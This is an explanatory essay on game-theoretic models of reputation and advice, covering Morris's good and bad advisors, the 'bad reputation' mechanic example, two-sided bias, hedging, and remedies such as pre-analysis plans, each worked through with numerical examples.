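Equilibria that meet both conditions always exist, but in the one Morris constructs to prove this, the advisor babbles in every period except when one rare kind of decision comes up. The good advisor then tells the truth and the bad advisor says 1. These decisions are so rare that neither advisor cares much about her reputation. Two people with the same goals could therefore talk forever and almost never exchange any information. The appendix also extends Proposition 2, showing that in every equilibrium of this kind, for any given reputation, the advisor babbles whenever the current decision matters little enough to the decision maker. These periods don't help her build trust either, because he learns nothing about her from an empty message.

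Morris then makes all decisions equally important and asks whether an extremely patient good advisor would be truthful. Suppose she always is, while the bad advisor cares almost only about the present and always says 1. Suppose also that the decision maker is nearly certain he faces the bad advisor, and that the good advisor's signal is 1. If she says 0, he makes a worse decision today but becomes certain that she is good. If she honestly says 1, he still distrusts her, but only until she gets a signal of 0, because reporting it will prove that she is good.

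She gets a signal of 0 half the time. Lying today therefore helps her only in later periods when she has a signal of 1 and has not yet had a 0. The chance of this is one half in the next period, a quarter in the one after, and so on, which adds up to one period. However long the relationship lasts, what she gains by lying is about one decision's worth of trust. She lies if that is worth more than today's harm, which gives the condition

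2û(½) < û(1 − γ) + û(γ)

where û(q) is her expected payoff, given a signal of 1, when the decision maker believes that state 1 has probability q.

Morris notes that the condition holds for some payoff functions. For example, an investor's gains and losses might be nearly proportional to the amount he invests, while he minds a loss 1.5 times as much as he likes an equal gain. He invests almost nothing when the chance of a gain is 25% or 50%, and almost everything when it is 75%. A false 0 from an advisor he distrusts does almost no harm, because he would have invested almost nothing even if she had reported 1.

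The condition fails for the squared loss that Morris uses in the main text. With γ = 3/4, the left side is −0.5 and the right side is −0.625. It also fails at every other value of γ, because today's harm is always three times the gain. Under squared loss, the example therefore gives a patient good advisor no reason to lie.

Morris writes in the main text that "an informative equilibrium may not exist" even if the good advisor is arbitrarily patient and the bad one arbitrarily impatient. The appendix shows only that, for some payoffs, there is no equilibrium in which the good advisor always tells the truth, so she could still tell it some of the time. The example also assumes that the bad advisor never hides her bias. If bad advisors sometimes said 0, a good advisor would need longer to clear her name, and a quick lie would clear it less completely.

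### The honest mechanic

Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, a later lecture of the same MIT course, discusses Morris's paper and Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003) under the heading of "bad reputation". In both papers, concern for reputation pushes people towards the wrong kind of effort and makes outcomes worse. In Ely and Välimäki's model, the wish to look good destroys all the gains from a relationship. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is reputation bad?*, set out this example and work out when the result holds.

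A mechanic serves a series of customers, each of whom comes once. Every car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A customer who hires her gains u from the right repair and loses w from the wrong one, where w is larger than u. If he stays away, both get nothing. An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as her customer, while a dishonest one always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs she has made, but not whether they were the right ones.

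If customers know that the mechanic is honest, she makes the right repairs and everyone hires her. Suppose instead that they think there is a 10% chance that she is dishonest, and let u be 1 and w be 2. An honest mechanic replaces the engine half the time and a dishonest one always does, so each new engine doubles the odds that she is dishonest. After one, two, three, four and five engines in a row, the probability that she is dishonest is 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and 78%. If she makes the right repairs when honest, hiring her is worthwhile only if that probability is below two thirds. After the fifth engine in a row, nobody hires her again, because she can't change anyone's mind without customers.

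A customer arrives after a mechanic has replaced four engines in a row. If his car also needs a new engine, an honest mechanic who replaces it will never work again. If she does a tune-up instead, she proves that she isn't the dishonest kind, and all later customers will hire her. If she is patient, she does the tune-up. The customer can work this out, so he expects a tune-up from an honest mechanic and a new engine from a dishonest one, whatever his car needs. Either repair is wrong half the time, and he would lose 0.5 on average by hiring her, so he stays away.

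The fourth engine now ends her business, and the customer before him can reason in the same way, as can each earlier customer back to the first, who also stays away. Ely and colleagues report that the honest mechanic's payoff in any equilibrium approaches zero as she becomes more patient.

The honest mechanic has the same problem as Morris's good advisor: the right action is also what a bad type would do, and a wrong one would show that she isn't a bad type. But the loss is larger for the mechanic because customers can leave. Morris's decision maker always hears the next message, so an uninformative message affects only one decision, and the good advisor can still give honest advice later. Mechanics lose all their business, and the problem gets worse when they are more patient.

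This result depends on each customer coming only once. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when all the parties have long-run objectives. Unlike a one-time customer, a taxi company that will need repairs for years has a reason to try a mechanic it doubts, because it will benefit from what it learns about her.

### Which relationships collapse

Ely and colleagues extend the example to a general class of games between one long-lived player and a series of short-lived ones. They prove that the long-lived player, if patient enough, does almost no better than if everyone stayed away, provided that the game has these features:

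- The short-lived players can stay away, and learn nothing new about the long-lived player while they do.
- They take part only if they think a "friendly" action, such as an honest repair, is likely enough.
- Friendly actions sometimes produce a bad sign, such as a new engine, which unfriendly actions produce more often.
- For every friendly action that the long-lived player could be induced to take, some other action makes all the bad signs less likely and all the other signs more likely.
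- Staying away is the worst thing that the short-lived players can do to the long-lived one.
- Players who are unconditionally friendly are rare enough compared with those who are unconditionally unfriendly.

The last condition excludes a mechanic who is honest by nature and makes the right repair whatever it does to her reputation. If customers think such mechanics are common enough, they will come no matter how strategic mechanics behave. A strategic mechanic can then do one tune-up regardless of what the car needs, which shows that she isn't dishonest, and repair cars properly from then on. But for any fixed ratio of honest-by-nature mechanics to dishonest ones, even a hundred to one, the collapse still happens if both are rare enough among mechanics as a whole.

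Better information doesn't always prevent the collapse. Even if customers learn whether each repaired car ran afterwards, the collapse still occurs if the mechanic's diagnosis is sometimes wrong, because a car that still doesn't run doesn't prove that she was dishonest. The more accurate her diagnoses are, the more patient she has to be for the result to apply. The theorem never applies if later players see both what the long-lived player did and what she would have done with a different diagnosis. In that case, if a single action would bring customers in, she can take it once to distinguish herself from the bad type, then carry on as though nobody had suspected her.

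Money can also solve the mechanic's problem. If she can give a customer enough cash that he would come whatever repair she made, she can pay early on to show that she isn't dishonest. The cash is a costly signal of the kind that Morris's advisor lacks, because its value doesn't depend on what the customer believes about her. A gift too small to bring customers in by itself has no effect. The threat of something worse than losing customers can also keep her honest, if she risks it by avoiding needed repairs.

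The same logic applies to a teacher whom students judge by past evaluations. Honest evaluations are good 90% of the time if she teaches well, and 10% of the time if she teaches badly. She can also manipulate them so that they are always good, at some loss to herself. If students are sure that she has ordinary motives, she prefers to teach well and leave the evaluations alone. If students instead see a small chance that she is a bad teacher, she has a reason to manipulate the evaluations so that a run of bad luck doesn't empty her class. But once she manipulates them, teaching well no longer improves them. Students foresee this, and if she is patient, almost nobody enrols.

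Morris's game does not meet these conditions. His decision maker can't leave and cares about later decisions, and his bad advisor chooses her messages strategically instead of following a fixed rule as the bad mechanic does. So the theorem does not imply that all the information in the advisor's messages would disappear in a long relationship.

But a lasting relationship with one listener isn't always enough to prevent the problem. *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting* (Deb, Mitchell and Pai, 2022) studies a principal who repeatedly chooses between a safe option and an expert. The expert knows whether she can produce anything of value, and wants the principal to keep trying her either way. The main finding is that reputational incentives can be "exceedingly strong" unless the two coordinate on the most inefficient behaviour possible. A discussion-paper version relates the result to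 online content markets, term limits for politicians and experts inside organisations.

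## What changes if the suspected bias is of another kind, or runs both ways?

The results so far depend on a bad advisor who pushes one known decision whatever the facts. In an appendix, Morris points out that this advisor could want exactly what the decision maker wants and still be certain, before seeing any evidence, that the state is 1. She would then push for a high action because she thinks it right, not out of greed or prejudice, and Morris's two propositions would still hold. So a scientist may fear looking like a zealot for the same reason she fears looking like a racist, because in both cases the listener knows in advance which message such a person would send.

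### An enemy who wants the wrong decision

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies how people decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. In his model the bad advisor is an enemy who wants action 0 when the state is 1 and action 1 when the state is 0. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* extends the model to advisors whose private information is sometimes wrong, such as insiders and market gurus. A guru who can trade on either side of the market gains by misleading followers in either direction, whereas an advisor with surplus stock only wants people to buy.

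Suppose that 80 of 100 advisors are good and honest and 20 are enemies who always report the opposite of their signal. Signals are right three times in four. If the asset is going to do well, 60 good advisors say "buy" and 20 say "hold off". Among the enemies, 15 have the right signal and say "hold off", and 5 have the wrong one and say "buy". So 60 of the 65 advisors who were right are good, compared with 20 of the 35 who were wrong. An advisor's reputation starts at 0.80, then rises to 0.92 if she was right or falls to 0.57 if she was wrong. The figures are the same if the asset does badly.

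The investor therefore judges her by her accuracy, whichever message she sent. A good advisor with a signal of 1 can expect a reputation of 0.84 if she says "buy" and 0.66 if she says "hold off", so honesty is better for both today's decision and her reputation. If the 20 bad advisors instead had surplus stock to sell, a correct "buy" would have lowered her reputation from 0.80 to 0.75.

Enemies who care about the future will not always lie. Sobel's abstract describes people who become credible by being reliable, then sometimes find it worthwhile to exploit that reputation. Suppose the enemies lie only half the time. An advisor's reputation is then 0.86 after she has been right and 0.67 after she has been wrong. Accuracy still helps her reputation, but less than it would if enemies always lied. It would stop helping only if enemies never lied, but then lying would not hurt their reputations,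 so they would start again.

Benabou and Laroque show that noisy signals help an opportunistic advisor. Honest advisors are sometimes wrong too, so a false report never proves bad intent, and the opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without being fully found out. Benabou and Laroque conclude that restrictions on trading by insiders may be needed where truthfulness is hard to verify.

Both papers assumed that the good advisor always tells the truth. Morris observes that the equilibria in both would still hold if she also cared about her reputation. Fear of looking like an enemy can make an advisor careful, but it gives her no reason to avoid giving a particular opinion.

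### Two biases that balance

Suppose the investor suspects bias in both directions. Some advisors have stock to sell and always say "buy", while others have bet on a fall and always say "hold off". Of 100 advisors, 60 are good and 20 are in each biased group.

If the good advisors are honest and the asset does well, 45 of them say "buy", along with 20 biased advisors, and 15 say "hold off", along with the other 20 biased advisors. An advisor who was right ends with a reputation of 45/65, or 0.69, and one who was wrong ends with 15/35, or 0.43. The figures are again the same if the asset does badly. A good advisor can expect a reputation of 0.63 if she reports her signal honestly and 0.49 if she misreports it. Morris notes that with two signals and symmetric biases, there is always an equilibrium in which the good advisor tells the truth.

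He adds that the biased advisors always announce their favourite message in this equilibrium, but that depends on how much they care about the present. A seller with a bad signal also expects a reputation of 0.63 if she is honest and 0.49 if she lies, so if she values her reputation enough she will sometimes be honest. The good advisor's incentive remains, because biased advisors who lie even occasionally are still wrong more often than good ones.

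Suspicions of bias in opposite directions remove the pressure to misreport only if they are similar in strength, though they don't have to be equal. With 25 sellers and 15 advisors betting on a fall, a good advisor with a signal of 1 still has a slightly better reputation after saying "buy" (0.58) than after saying "hold off" (0.56). With 30 sellers and 10 betting on a fall, her reputation is 0.53 after "buy" and 0.65 after a false "hold off", so she is again under pressure to misreport.

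### A middle answer changes the result

The two-sided case works out well partly because the advisor can send only two messages. Morris expects that with more states and signals, messages would cluster in the middle, which would lose information in a different way. He gives no proof, so an invented example is useful here.

An economist advises an official on a minimum wage. Her evidence is equally likely to support a cut, support a rise, or be too mixed to support a change. The official's best action is 0 for a cut, ½ for no change and 1 for a rise, and his loss is the squared distance between his action and the best one. He knows that 60% of economists are unbiased, 20% always want a rise and 20% always want a cut. He judges whether the economist is biased from her message alone.

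Suppose at first that good economists report what they found and extremists say what they want. Twenty good economists say "raise", 20 say "cut" and 20 say "keep". Another 20 economists, all extremists, say "raise", and 20 more say "cut". Anyone who says "keep" must be good, so her reputation rises from 0.60 to 1. Only half of those who say "raise" or "cut" are good, so their reputation falls to 0.50.

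A good economist whose evidence supports a rise would like the official to choose 1. If she says "raise", he chooses only 0.75, because half the people who say it would have said it anyway. If she says "keep", he chooses 0.50. The squared distance from 1 is then 0.250 instead of 0.063, so saying "keep" makes today's decision worse by 0.188 but adds 0.50 to her reputation. Let W be the harm she would accept to move her reputation from 0 to 1, where the harm of the worst possible mistake, a cut when a rise was right, is 1. She says "keep" if W is above 0.375.

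If other good economists do the same, the cost of saying "keep" falls and the reward grows:

| Share of their one-sided findings that good economists report | Good economists among those who say "raise" | Official's action after "raise" | Cost today of saying "keep" instead | Gain in reputation | Official's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 of 40 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.50 | 0.117 |
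| Half | 10 of 30 | 0.67 | 0.139 | 0.67 | 0.150 |
| None | 0 of 20 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.167 |

An economist with W = 0.4 will say "keep" even if everyone else is honest. With W = 0.3, she will be honest if the others are, but not if half of them have started to hide their findings, because W then needs to exceed only 0.21 for her to hide hers too. So the same profession could end up candid or vague, depending on what its members expect of one another.

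So far the extremists have not reacted. If a few of them imitate the middle while good economists are still honest, they make honesty easier. Suppose a fifth of each extremist group says "keep". Then 20 of the 28 people who say "keep" are good, a reputation of 0.71, and 20 of the 36 who say "raise" are good, a reputation of 0.56. Saying "keep" instead of "raise" now adds only 0.16 to a good economist's reputation, and she loses 0.20 today by doing so because "raise" has become more credible. She would misreport only if W were above 1.26. Extremists lose influence whenever they say "keep", so they will not say it so often that it stops earning a better reputation than "raise".

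If instead all the good economists already say "keep", only extremists say "raise" or "cut", and the official ignores both messages. Extremists then lose reputation by speaking their minds and gain nothing, so they say "keep" too. Everyone's reputation stays at 0.60, and the official's expected loss is 0.167, the same as if he had asked nobody.

Letting the official learn later which policy was right does little to prevent this. Suppose a good economist's evidence points to the right policy half the time and to each of the others a quarter of the time. If good economists are honest and extremists say what they want, the official who hears "raise" will put the probability that the economist is good at 0.60 if raising was right and 0.43 if it was wrong. If the economist says "keep", that probability is 1 either way, because extremists never say "keep".

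The example shows that, for some preferences, it is not stable for every advisor to speak according to type, and it shows how clustering could then start. It doesn't show that messages must cluster with other mixes of advisors or a finer scale of answers.

*A Theory of Conformity* (Bernheim, 1994), the model to which Morris compares his conjecture, derives clustering, but in a setting without advice. People care about what they consume and about their status, which depends on what others infer about their tastes from their behaviour. When status matters enough, many people with different tastes adopt exactly the same behaviour, which Bernheim calls a rigid standard, but when it matters little, nobody conforms. Chen and Ishida explain that tastes in this model run from 0 to 2 and esteem is highest for people at 1, so those with moderate tastes converge to avoid being taken for extremists.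 Bernheim assumes which tastes people admire, whereas in the minimum wage example the official prefers good economists because their advice is more useful to him. Bernheim's conformists also have no evidence that anyone else needs, so policy information is lost only in Morris's setting.

### Hedging and honest uncertainty

*Hedging* here means giving a more noncommittal answer than the speaker's evidence warrants. In the example, an economist who says "keep, the evidence doesn't support a change" is reporting real uncertainty if their evidence is mixed, but hedging if they have good evidence for a rise. When half of the one-sided findings go unreported, 20 of the 40 good economists who say "keep" are hedging.

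The official can't tell a hedged answer from an honest report of mixed evidence by its wording if the hedger has copied that wording carefully. He could tell them apart if he had the evidence behind the answer. He could also compare how often advisors give the middle answer with how often the evidence is mixed. Good economists in the example have mixed evidence a third of the time, but when half of them hedge, they say "keep" two thirds of the time. This excess is a sign of hedging, but it doesn't identify the motive, because caution about being wrong or a wish to avoid an argument would produce the same excess.

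An advisor who gives a moderate conclusion is not hedging if the evidence supports it, and the extremists show that strong conclusions are not always honest. The official's average policy is still ½, as it was when everyone was candid, but he now makes no change in some cases where a change was right.

Two-sided suspicion can also become one-sided as an advisor speaks. Suppose a good economist honestly says "raise" when everyone is speaking by type. The official now knows that she isn't one of those who want a cut, and thinks she is equally likely to be good or to always want a rise. If a new question comes up and she says "raise" again, her reputation drops from 0.50 to 0.25, while either "keep" or "cut" takes it to 1. So after one honest "raise", she has a reason to say "keep" or "cut" next time, whether or not her evidence supports it.

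### A politician who wants to look neutral

*Signaling with Private Monitoring* (Cisternas and Kolb, 2020) centres on this sort of correction. An expert or politician has a hidden ideological bias, a number that may be positive or negative, with zero meaning unbiased. The average bias is zero before anyone has watched her. She takes positions continuously over a fixed period, and at every moment she prefers to act close to her bias. At the end she incurs a penalty equal to a weight ψ (psi) times the square of the bias that a news outlet then attributes to her, so appearing biased to either side is equally bad.

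The outlet tries to report her bias accurately, but its private sources give it only noisy information about what she does. Its reports may or may not reveal her current reputation to her. The paper finds that a politician who sees nothing of her reputation can do better than one who sees it exactly, even though we might expect knowing it to make it easier to manage.

Suppose two politicians have biases of 1 and 2. Each acts partly on her bias and corrects for the impression she thinks she has made. If they can see the outlet's estimate of their bias, and it is the same for both, they make the same correction, so the difference between their actions still shows which of them is more biased. If they can't see it, each has to guess it from her own past behaviour. The more biased one remembers acting more strongly, assumes she looks worse, and corrects more. Their actions move closer together,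 and the outlet learns less about either of them.

The expected penalty is smaller when the outlet learns less about the politician's bias. The outlet's estimates average to zero across all the politicians it might be watching, and by Bayes' rule they spread out more as it learns more. The expected penalty is ψ times the reduction in the outlet's uncertainty about the bias. So the politician can't mislead the outlet on average, and she can look more neutral overall only by revealing less about her bias.

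Not seeing her reputation also hurts her directly, because she can't respond to it and dislikes the added risk. Cisternas and Kolb prove that the benefit outweighs this harm when ψ is smaller than the variance of the noise in the outlet's sources divided by the initial variance of beliefs about her bias. The proof covers equilibria in which actions depend linearly on bias and beliefs. For a politician who sees her reputation imperfectly, they prove only that such an equilibrium exists when the period is short enough.

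Unlike an advisor, the politician in this model knows nothing about the world that anyone else needs. Her positions are also not cheap talk, because departing from her bias is a sacrifice for her whatever others believe. The audience loses information about her. The wish to look neutral makes biased people harder to recognise, and in the minimum wage example it also makes unbiased people less useful.

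### An honest advisor who says the suspect thing on purpose

In the original two-period game, a good advisor only misreports away from the suspected bias, so someone who says the suspect thing either believes it or is biased. Chen and Ishida find that this inference can fail in a longer relationship, where an unbiased expert sometimes says the suspect thing to improve her reputation, even though she knows it is false.

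They keep Morris's good and bad advisors and add an *honest type*, who always tells the truth, whatever the effect on her reputation. There are three decisions instead of two, and the advisor knows the state for certain. The bad advisor again favours message 1, so 0 is the politically correct message. They call it *anti-political correctness* when the good advisor says 1 although the state is 0.

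As an example, suppose there are 70 honest advisors, 15 good ones and 15 bad ones, and the state at the first decision is 0. The honest advisors say 0. All the good ones say 1, while 14 of the bad ones say 0 to blend in with the honest and one says 1. The decision maker then learns that the state was 0, so he knows that the 16 advisors who said 1 lied and are not the honest type, but 15 of them are good. Of the 84 who told the truth, 70 are honest and 14 are bad. The liars are therefore more likely to share his aims (94%) than the truth-tellers (83%).

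This pattern can last because good and bad advisors want influence at different times. An advisor who has said 0 is probably honest by nature, so the decision maker will listen to her at the second decision, and a bad advisor can exploit that straight away. An advisor who has said 1 has shown that she is strategic, so he will ignore her at the second decision, when even a good advisor would be tempted to misreport. At the last decision, reputation no longer matters to either type, so the good advisor will tell the truth, and he will believe her more because few bad advisors will have said 1. A good advisor who cares enough about the last decision is therefore willing to be ignored at the second.

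This result requires every part of the model. With only two decisions, good and bad advisors want the same reputation. If saying 1 improved it, the bad advisor would have an even stronger reason to say 1, because she also likes its effect on the decision, and the improvement would vanish. With a third decision and an honest type, the two may want different reputations, since the bad advisor may want to look honest while the good advisor wants to look good.

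Their main theorem guarantees such an equilibrium when honest types are common enough and the last decision matters enough to the good advisor. It also assumes that the decision maker's possible gain in state 1 has no upper limit. This ensures that a good or bad advisor who has revealed that she is not the honest type conveys nothing at the second decision, which keeps the analysis manageable. Most real decisions don't offer unlimited gains, so the theorem shows that anti-political correctness is possible but gives little indication of how common it might be.

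The false message makes the first decision worse but helps to sort advisors for later ones. In one case that Chen and Ishida work out, the last decision is worth x₃/(8(1 − t)) to the decision maker, where x₃ is its weight and t is the probability that his advisor is good or honest. Without sorting, t is 0.85 in the population above and the last decision is worth 0.83x₃. If we sort the hundred advisors by their first message alone, the last decision is worth 2x₃ with one of the 16 who said 1 and 0.75x₃ with one of the 84 who said 0, an average of 0.95x₃. Chen and Ishida prove that the decision maker gains overall in this case when the earlier decisions hardly matter to him and bad advisors care far more about the second decision than the third. The gain is large because the value grows without limit as t approaches 1, which again reflects the unlimited payoff.

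An appendix to the paper shows that a good advisor can falsely say the suspect thing even without honest types and with the squared loss that Morris uses. The example works only if both parties expect their conversation at the second decision to be informative if she said 0 at the first and uninformative if she said 1. Chen and Ishida put little weight on the example because nothing in the model explains why the parties would expect this.

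## What would let the honest advisor tell the truth?

It is hard to change what listeners suspect, but sometimes easy to change the conditions under which advisors speak. In Morris's game, the advisor's signal is sometimes wrong, and she can't prove what it was. Nobody pays her for being right, the decision maker responds to her however he likes, and she has no objection to lying. Morris discusses relaxing each of these assumptions but gives no numbers. The figures below apply his points to the investor and his financial advisor, using the same values as before: signals that are right three times in four, a starting reputation of 1/2, and weights of 1 on everything except x₁, the importance of today's decision to the investor and the good advisor.

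### Signals that are never wrong, or that she can prove later

Suppose the advisor's signal is always right. Morris points out that good and bad advisors can then both tell the truth in equilibrium, if they care enough about the second decision and the investor concludes that anyone whose message doesn't match the outcome is bad. A bad advisor who falsely says "buy" raises the investor's action today from 0 to 1, but tomorrow her "buy" will lead him to choose only 0.50 instead of 0.67. She tells the truth if tomorrow's decision matters to her at least six times as much as today's.

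The good advisor is honest whatever the weights, even if bad advisors always say "buy". If the asset does well, both good and bad advisors will have said "buy", so her reputation stays at 1/2. A false "hold off" would expose her as a liar and reduce her reputation to zero.

This depends on the investor attributing a false "hold off" to an advisor with stock to sell, even though she has nothing to gain from it today. He could as easily think it came from a good advisor protecting her reputation, which would then rise to 1. The good advisor would then misreport once the later decision matters more than 16 times as much as today's. Bayes' rule doesn't settle which view he should take, because in equilibrium nobody sends a false "hold off".

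The ratio does determine whether advisors are honest once signals are slightly unreliable. If signals are right 99% of the time, honest advisors occasionally say "hold off" before a success. When bad advisors always say "buy", the decision maker must conclude that anyone who made this mistake is good. The pressure to misreport then returns, and honesty fails at a ratio close to 16. So this remedy needs signals with no errors, which few experts have.

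Letting the advisor prove afterwards what her signal was is more robust. If she keeps a dated copy of her analysis, she can show it once the asset has done well or badly. The investor can then compare her message with her signal instead of with the outcome. An honest advisor can show that her signal was wrong, and one who suppressed a favourable signal can't hide it. Morris notes that concern for reputation could then make advisors tell the truth.

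A record of the advisor's evidence helps only if the investor asks for it, understands it, and judges an advisor who refuses to show it as harshly as one whose record contradicts her. The record must also contain all her evidence, because an advisor who chooses which analysis to keep can justify whatever she said. Morris therefore limits his theory to "soft" information, such as an expert's overall judgement, which she can't put in a form that others can check.

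### Paying for accuracy, or fixing the response in advance

The investor could promise the advisor a bonus if her message turns out to be right. With a favourable signal she is right three times in four if she says "buy" and once in four if she says "hold off", so honesty earns her half the bonus on average. If x₁ is 0.08, just below the point at which honest advice fails, a bonus of about 0.002 is enough to make her honest. (The worst possible mistake in the later decision counts as 1.)

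If x₁ is 0.04, the honest advisor needs a bonus of about 0.019 to tell the truth. Since bad advisors also collect it whenever the asset does well, the investor pays 0.012 on average. Honest advice is worth only about 0.005 to him, counting both today's decision and what he learns about her for the next one. A bonus is therefore a cheap way to get honest advice when the decision is nearly important enough to elicit it without one, but it isn't worth paying for trivial decisions.

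A bonus that keeps good advisors honest does not make bad ones honest. If everyone were honest, a bad advisor with a signal of 0 could lie and raise the investor's action today from 0.25 to 0.75 without harming her reputation. She would need a bonus of 1 to tell the truth, which is as much as she would gain from moving the investor from buying nothing to buying as much as he can.

The investor could also commit in advance to a response to each message. Without a commitment, he chooses 0.25 after "hold off". If he commits to 0.10 instead, a false "hold off" does more harm, so a good advisor stays honest until the later decision matters 21 times as much as today's, up from 12 times. His expected loss today is then 0.235, which is worse than the 0.229 he would get if she were honest without the commitment, but better than the 0.250 he gets from babbling.

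The promise works only if the advisor believes the decision maker will keep it, although once he has heard "hold off" he would rather choose 0.25. The bonus works only if he can see how the asset did and she trusts him to pay. Morris says that a decision maker who could make either kind of promise generally would. Morris thinks his model fits public debate best, where the speaker and listener have no relationship beyond the conversation. But he also observes that editors rarely pay referees for accuracy, and that investors, politicians and personnel officers rarely commit in advance to how they will respond to advice.

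### An advisor who dislikes lying

So far the good advisor has objected to a false message only because of its effect on the decision. Morris considers an advisor who also likes telling the truth, whether or not anyone believes her.

In the collapse, a false "hold off" did less harm the more common it became, but an advisor who dislikes lying dislikes it just as much when nobody believes her. What she gives up to avoid looking biased no longer depends on the listener's beliefs, just as it didn't when the investor let her place the money herself.

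In the example, a good reputation is never worth more than 0.031 to the honest advisor in the later decision. If she dislikes lying by more than that, she tells the truth even if today's decision is trivial and every other good advisor is lying. Babbling is then no longer an equilibrium, because her messages follow her signal even when the investor ignores them, which gives him a reason to start listening.

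She needs only a small distaste for lying, worth 0.031, because she wants a good reputation only for its effect on one later decision. If her pay rises in proportion to her reputation, her distaste for lying and the harm she sees in a worse decision must together outweigh 63% of what a perfect reputation is worth to her.

This remedy requires less of the listener than the others, since he doesn't have to check, pay or promise anything. But he must know that good advisors feel this way, or he will ignore the advisor even when she is honest. The remedy also covers only false statements, so an advisor who would never lie may still leave something out.

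### Why proof is not enough

Advisors who can't lie may still hide the truth to avoid looking biased. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) studies advisors who hold *hard information*, which they can withhold but not fabricate. Even when a fact is proven, people can still ask what kind of person would have found it or would want to mention it.

Orzach begins with a case of this kind. The economist Roland Fryer has alleged that Harvard colleagues told him not to publish data showing no racial disparities in the police's use of high-level force, because doing so would ruin his career. The advice, as he describes it, was about his career and didn't depend on the data being wrong.

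In the model, good and bad advisors may differ in how likely they are to have the relevant fact. Both want to be seen as good. Suppose an official must adopt or reject a programme that has a 40% chance of working. Of 100 advisors, 80 are good and want him to decide correctly, while 20 are bad and want him to adopt it regardless. Some advisors have proof of whether it works, and the rest have no evidence. An advisor can show her proof or claim to have none, and nobody can check that claim.

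Suppose that 20% of the good advisors have proof, compared with 60% of the bad ones, who have looked harder for it. That is 16 good advisors and 12 bad ones. If all of them who found that the programme works show it, the official will think that the person showing him the proof is good with probability 16/28, or 0.57. Orzach's general formula for this upper limit is

p·q_good / (p·q_good + (1 − p)·q_bad)

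where p is the share of good advisors and each q is the probability that an advisor of that type holds proof. Reputations have to average 0.80, and those who show this proof fall below that, so an advisor who says she has none keeps at least 0.80. Showing the proof therefore lowers her reputation by at least 0.23.

Without proof, the official rejects the programme. He would reject it even if he thought that everyone with good news was hiding it and everyone with bad news was sharing it, because the programme would still have only a 48% chance of working. So an advisor who hides good news causes the wrong decision.

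Let a wrong decision count as a harm of 1 to a good advisor, and let W be the harm she would accept to move her reputation from 0 to 1. She hides the proof if 0.23 × W is greater than 1, or W is above about 4.4. Once good advisors hide it, anyone who shows it must be bad. A bad advisor gains 2 from getting the programme adopted, but she hides the proof too, because showing it now takes her reputation from at least 0.80 to zero, a loss she values at 3.5 or more. Orzach's mathematical proof, which relies on the bad advisor's larger gain, gives a more cautious threshold of about 8.75 for these numbers.

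The official, the good advisor and the bad advisor all want the programme adopted when it works. At least one of them may have proof that it works, yet the official still rejects the programme.

The direction of the effect depends on who is more likely to have the facts. The table gives the advisor's reputation if everyone shows whatever proof they have.

| Good advisors with proof | Bad advisors with proof | Reputation after showing proof | Reputation after showing none |
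|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.67 |

In the last row, concern for reputation encourages disclosure. Orzach proves that the decision maker can learn everything that advisors know only if good advisors are more likely than bad ones to have information and both types care enough about their reputations. Bad advisors who cared less would hide facts that don't suit them.

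When bad advisors are more likely than good ones to have the facts, some information may still get through. In another of Orzach's examples, the decision is a number on a scale, and bad advisors want it as high as possible. If reputation matters enough, advisors suppress every fact that would raise the decision above what the official would choose without information. But there is always an equilibrium in which good advisors share every fact that would lower the decision. The official then hears only facts that point away from the suspected bias.

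How much this matters depends on whether biased people are more likely to know the facts. Orzach assumes they are but doesn't measure it. He gives reasons why this might be so: financial advisors who earn large commissions have stronger incentives to acquire information, and Loury remarked that people committed to justice kept out of technical arguments about the boycott of South Africa. Cheap talk doesn't need this assumption, because an advisor who knows nothing can claim to know something.

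### Promising to publish before seeing the data

Orzach proposes that the advisor choose a disclosure policy before she knows what she will find, and let the decision maker see that policy. He proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the good advisor commits to disclosing everything and the decision maker believes that an advisor who chooses any other policy is bad. If bad advisors care enough about their reputations, they make the same commitment, and the decision maker gets all the information that advisors hold.

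In the example, a bad advisor could instead promise to show failures and say nothing about successes. The official would conclude that she was bad, but he would still adopt the programme when she was silent, because the chance that it worked would then be 62.5%. The best selective policy, which shows only some of the failures, would get the programme adopted 80% of the time, compared with 24% under full disclosure. The extra adoptions are worth 1.12 to her, but her reputation would fall to zero, compared with an average of 0.70 under full disclosure. She therefore prefers full disclosure if W is above about 1.6. Advisors hid good news only when W was above about 4.4, so at those values all 100 advisors commit to full disclosure. The official is then wrong only when the programme works and his advisor has no proof, which happens 29% of the time, compared with 40% when advisors hid good news.

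Observing the advisor's disclosure policy matters because silence is ambiguous. In the example, 72 of the 100 advisors have nothing to show, and an advisor with an awkward fact looks the same as they do if she stays silent. When her policy is observed, she can't hide that it lets her leave things out. Choosing full disclosure also doesn't suggest that she holds the awkward fact, since she chooses before seeing the data.

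Proof that the programme works still carries a stigma. If the advisor turns out to have it, her reputation falls to 0.57, because bad advisors are more likely to have found it. But her promise means she can no longer avoid this by keeping quiet. She accepted that risk because refusing to promise would have taken her reputation to zero.

The closest thing to this in research is a *pre-analysis plan*, in which researchers state, before they see the data, which outcomes they will analyse. Orzach reports that about a third of economists running randomised trials submit one. The main purpose is to stop researchers from trying many analyses and publishing whichever gives a striking result. He argues that plans also protect results that a researcher would be afraid to publish by choice. In his example, a researcher studying the effects of admission to an elite college may want to report them separately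 by race, but drop the breakdown if it shows much larger gains for one race. If the plan includes the breakdown, she has to report it.

A plan on its own doesn't bind anyone. Orzach says that a sponsor, journal or professional body with access to the data must require researchers to report all the planned results and no others. A journal can also commit itself by accepting papers based on their plans, before the results are known, as the *Journal of Development Economics* does. It then can't reject a paper for fear that the findings would make the journal look biased.

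Plans take effort because researchers have to think through contingencies that may never arise. Some economists argue that this effort is unnecessary when other researchers can replicate a study and find its flaws. Orzach replies that nobody can replicate a study that its author never published.

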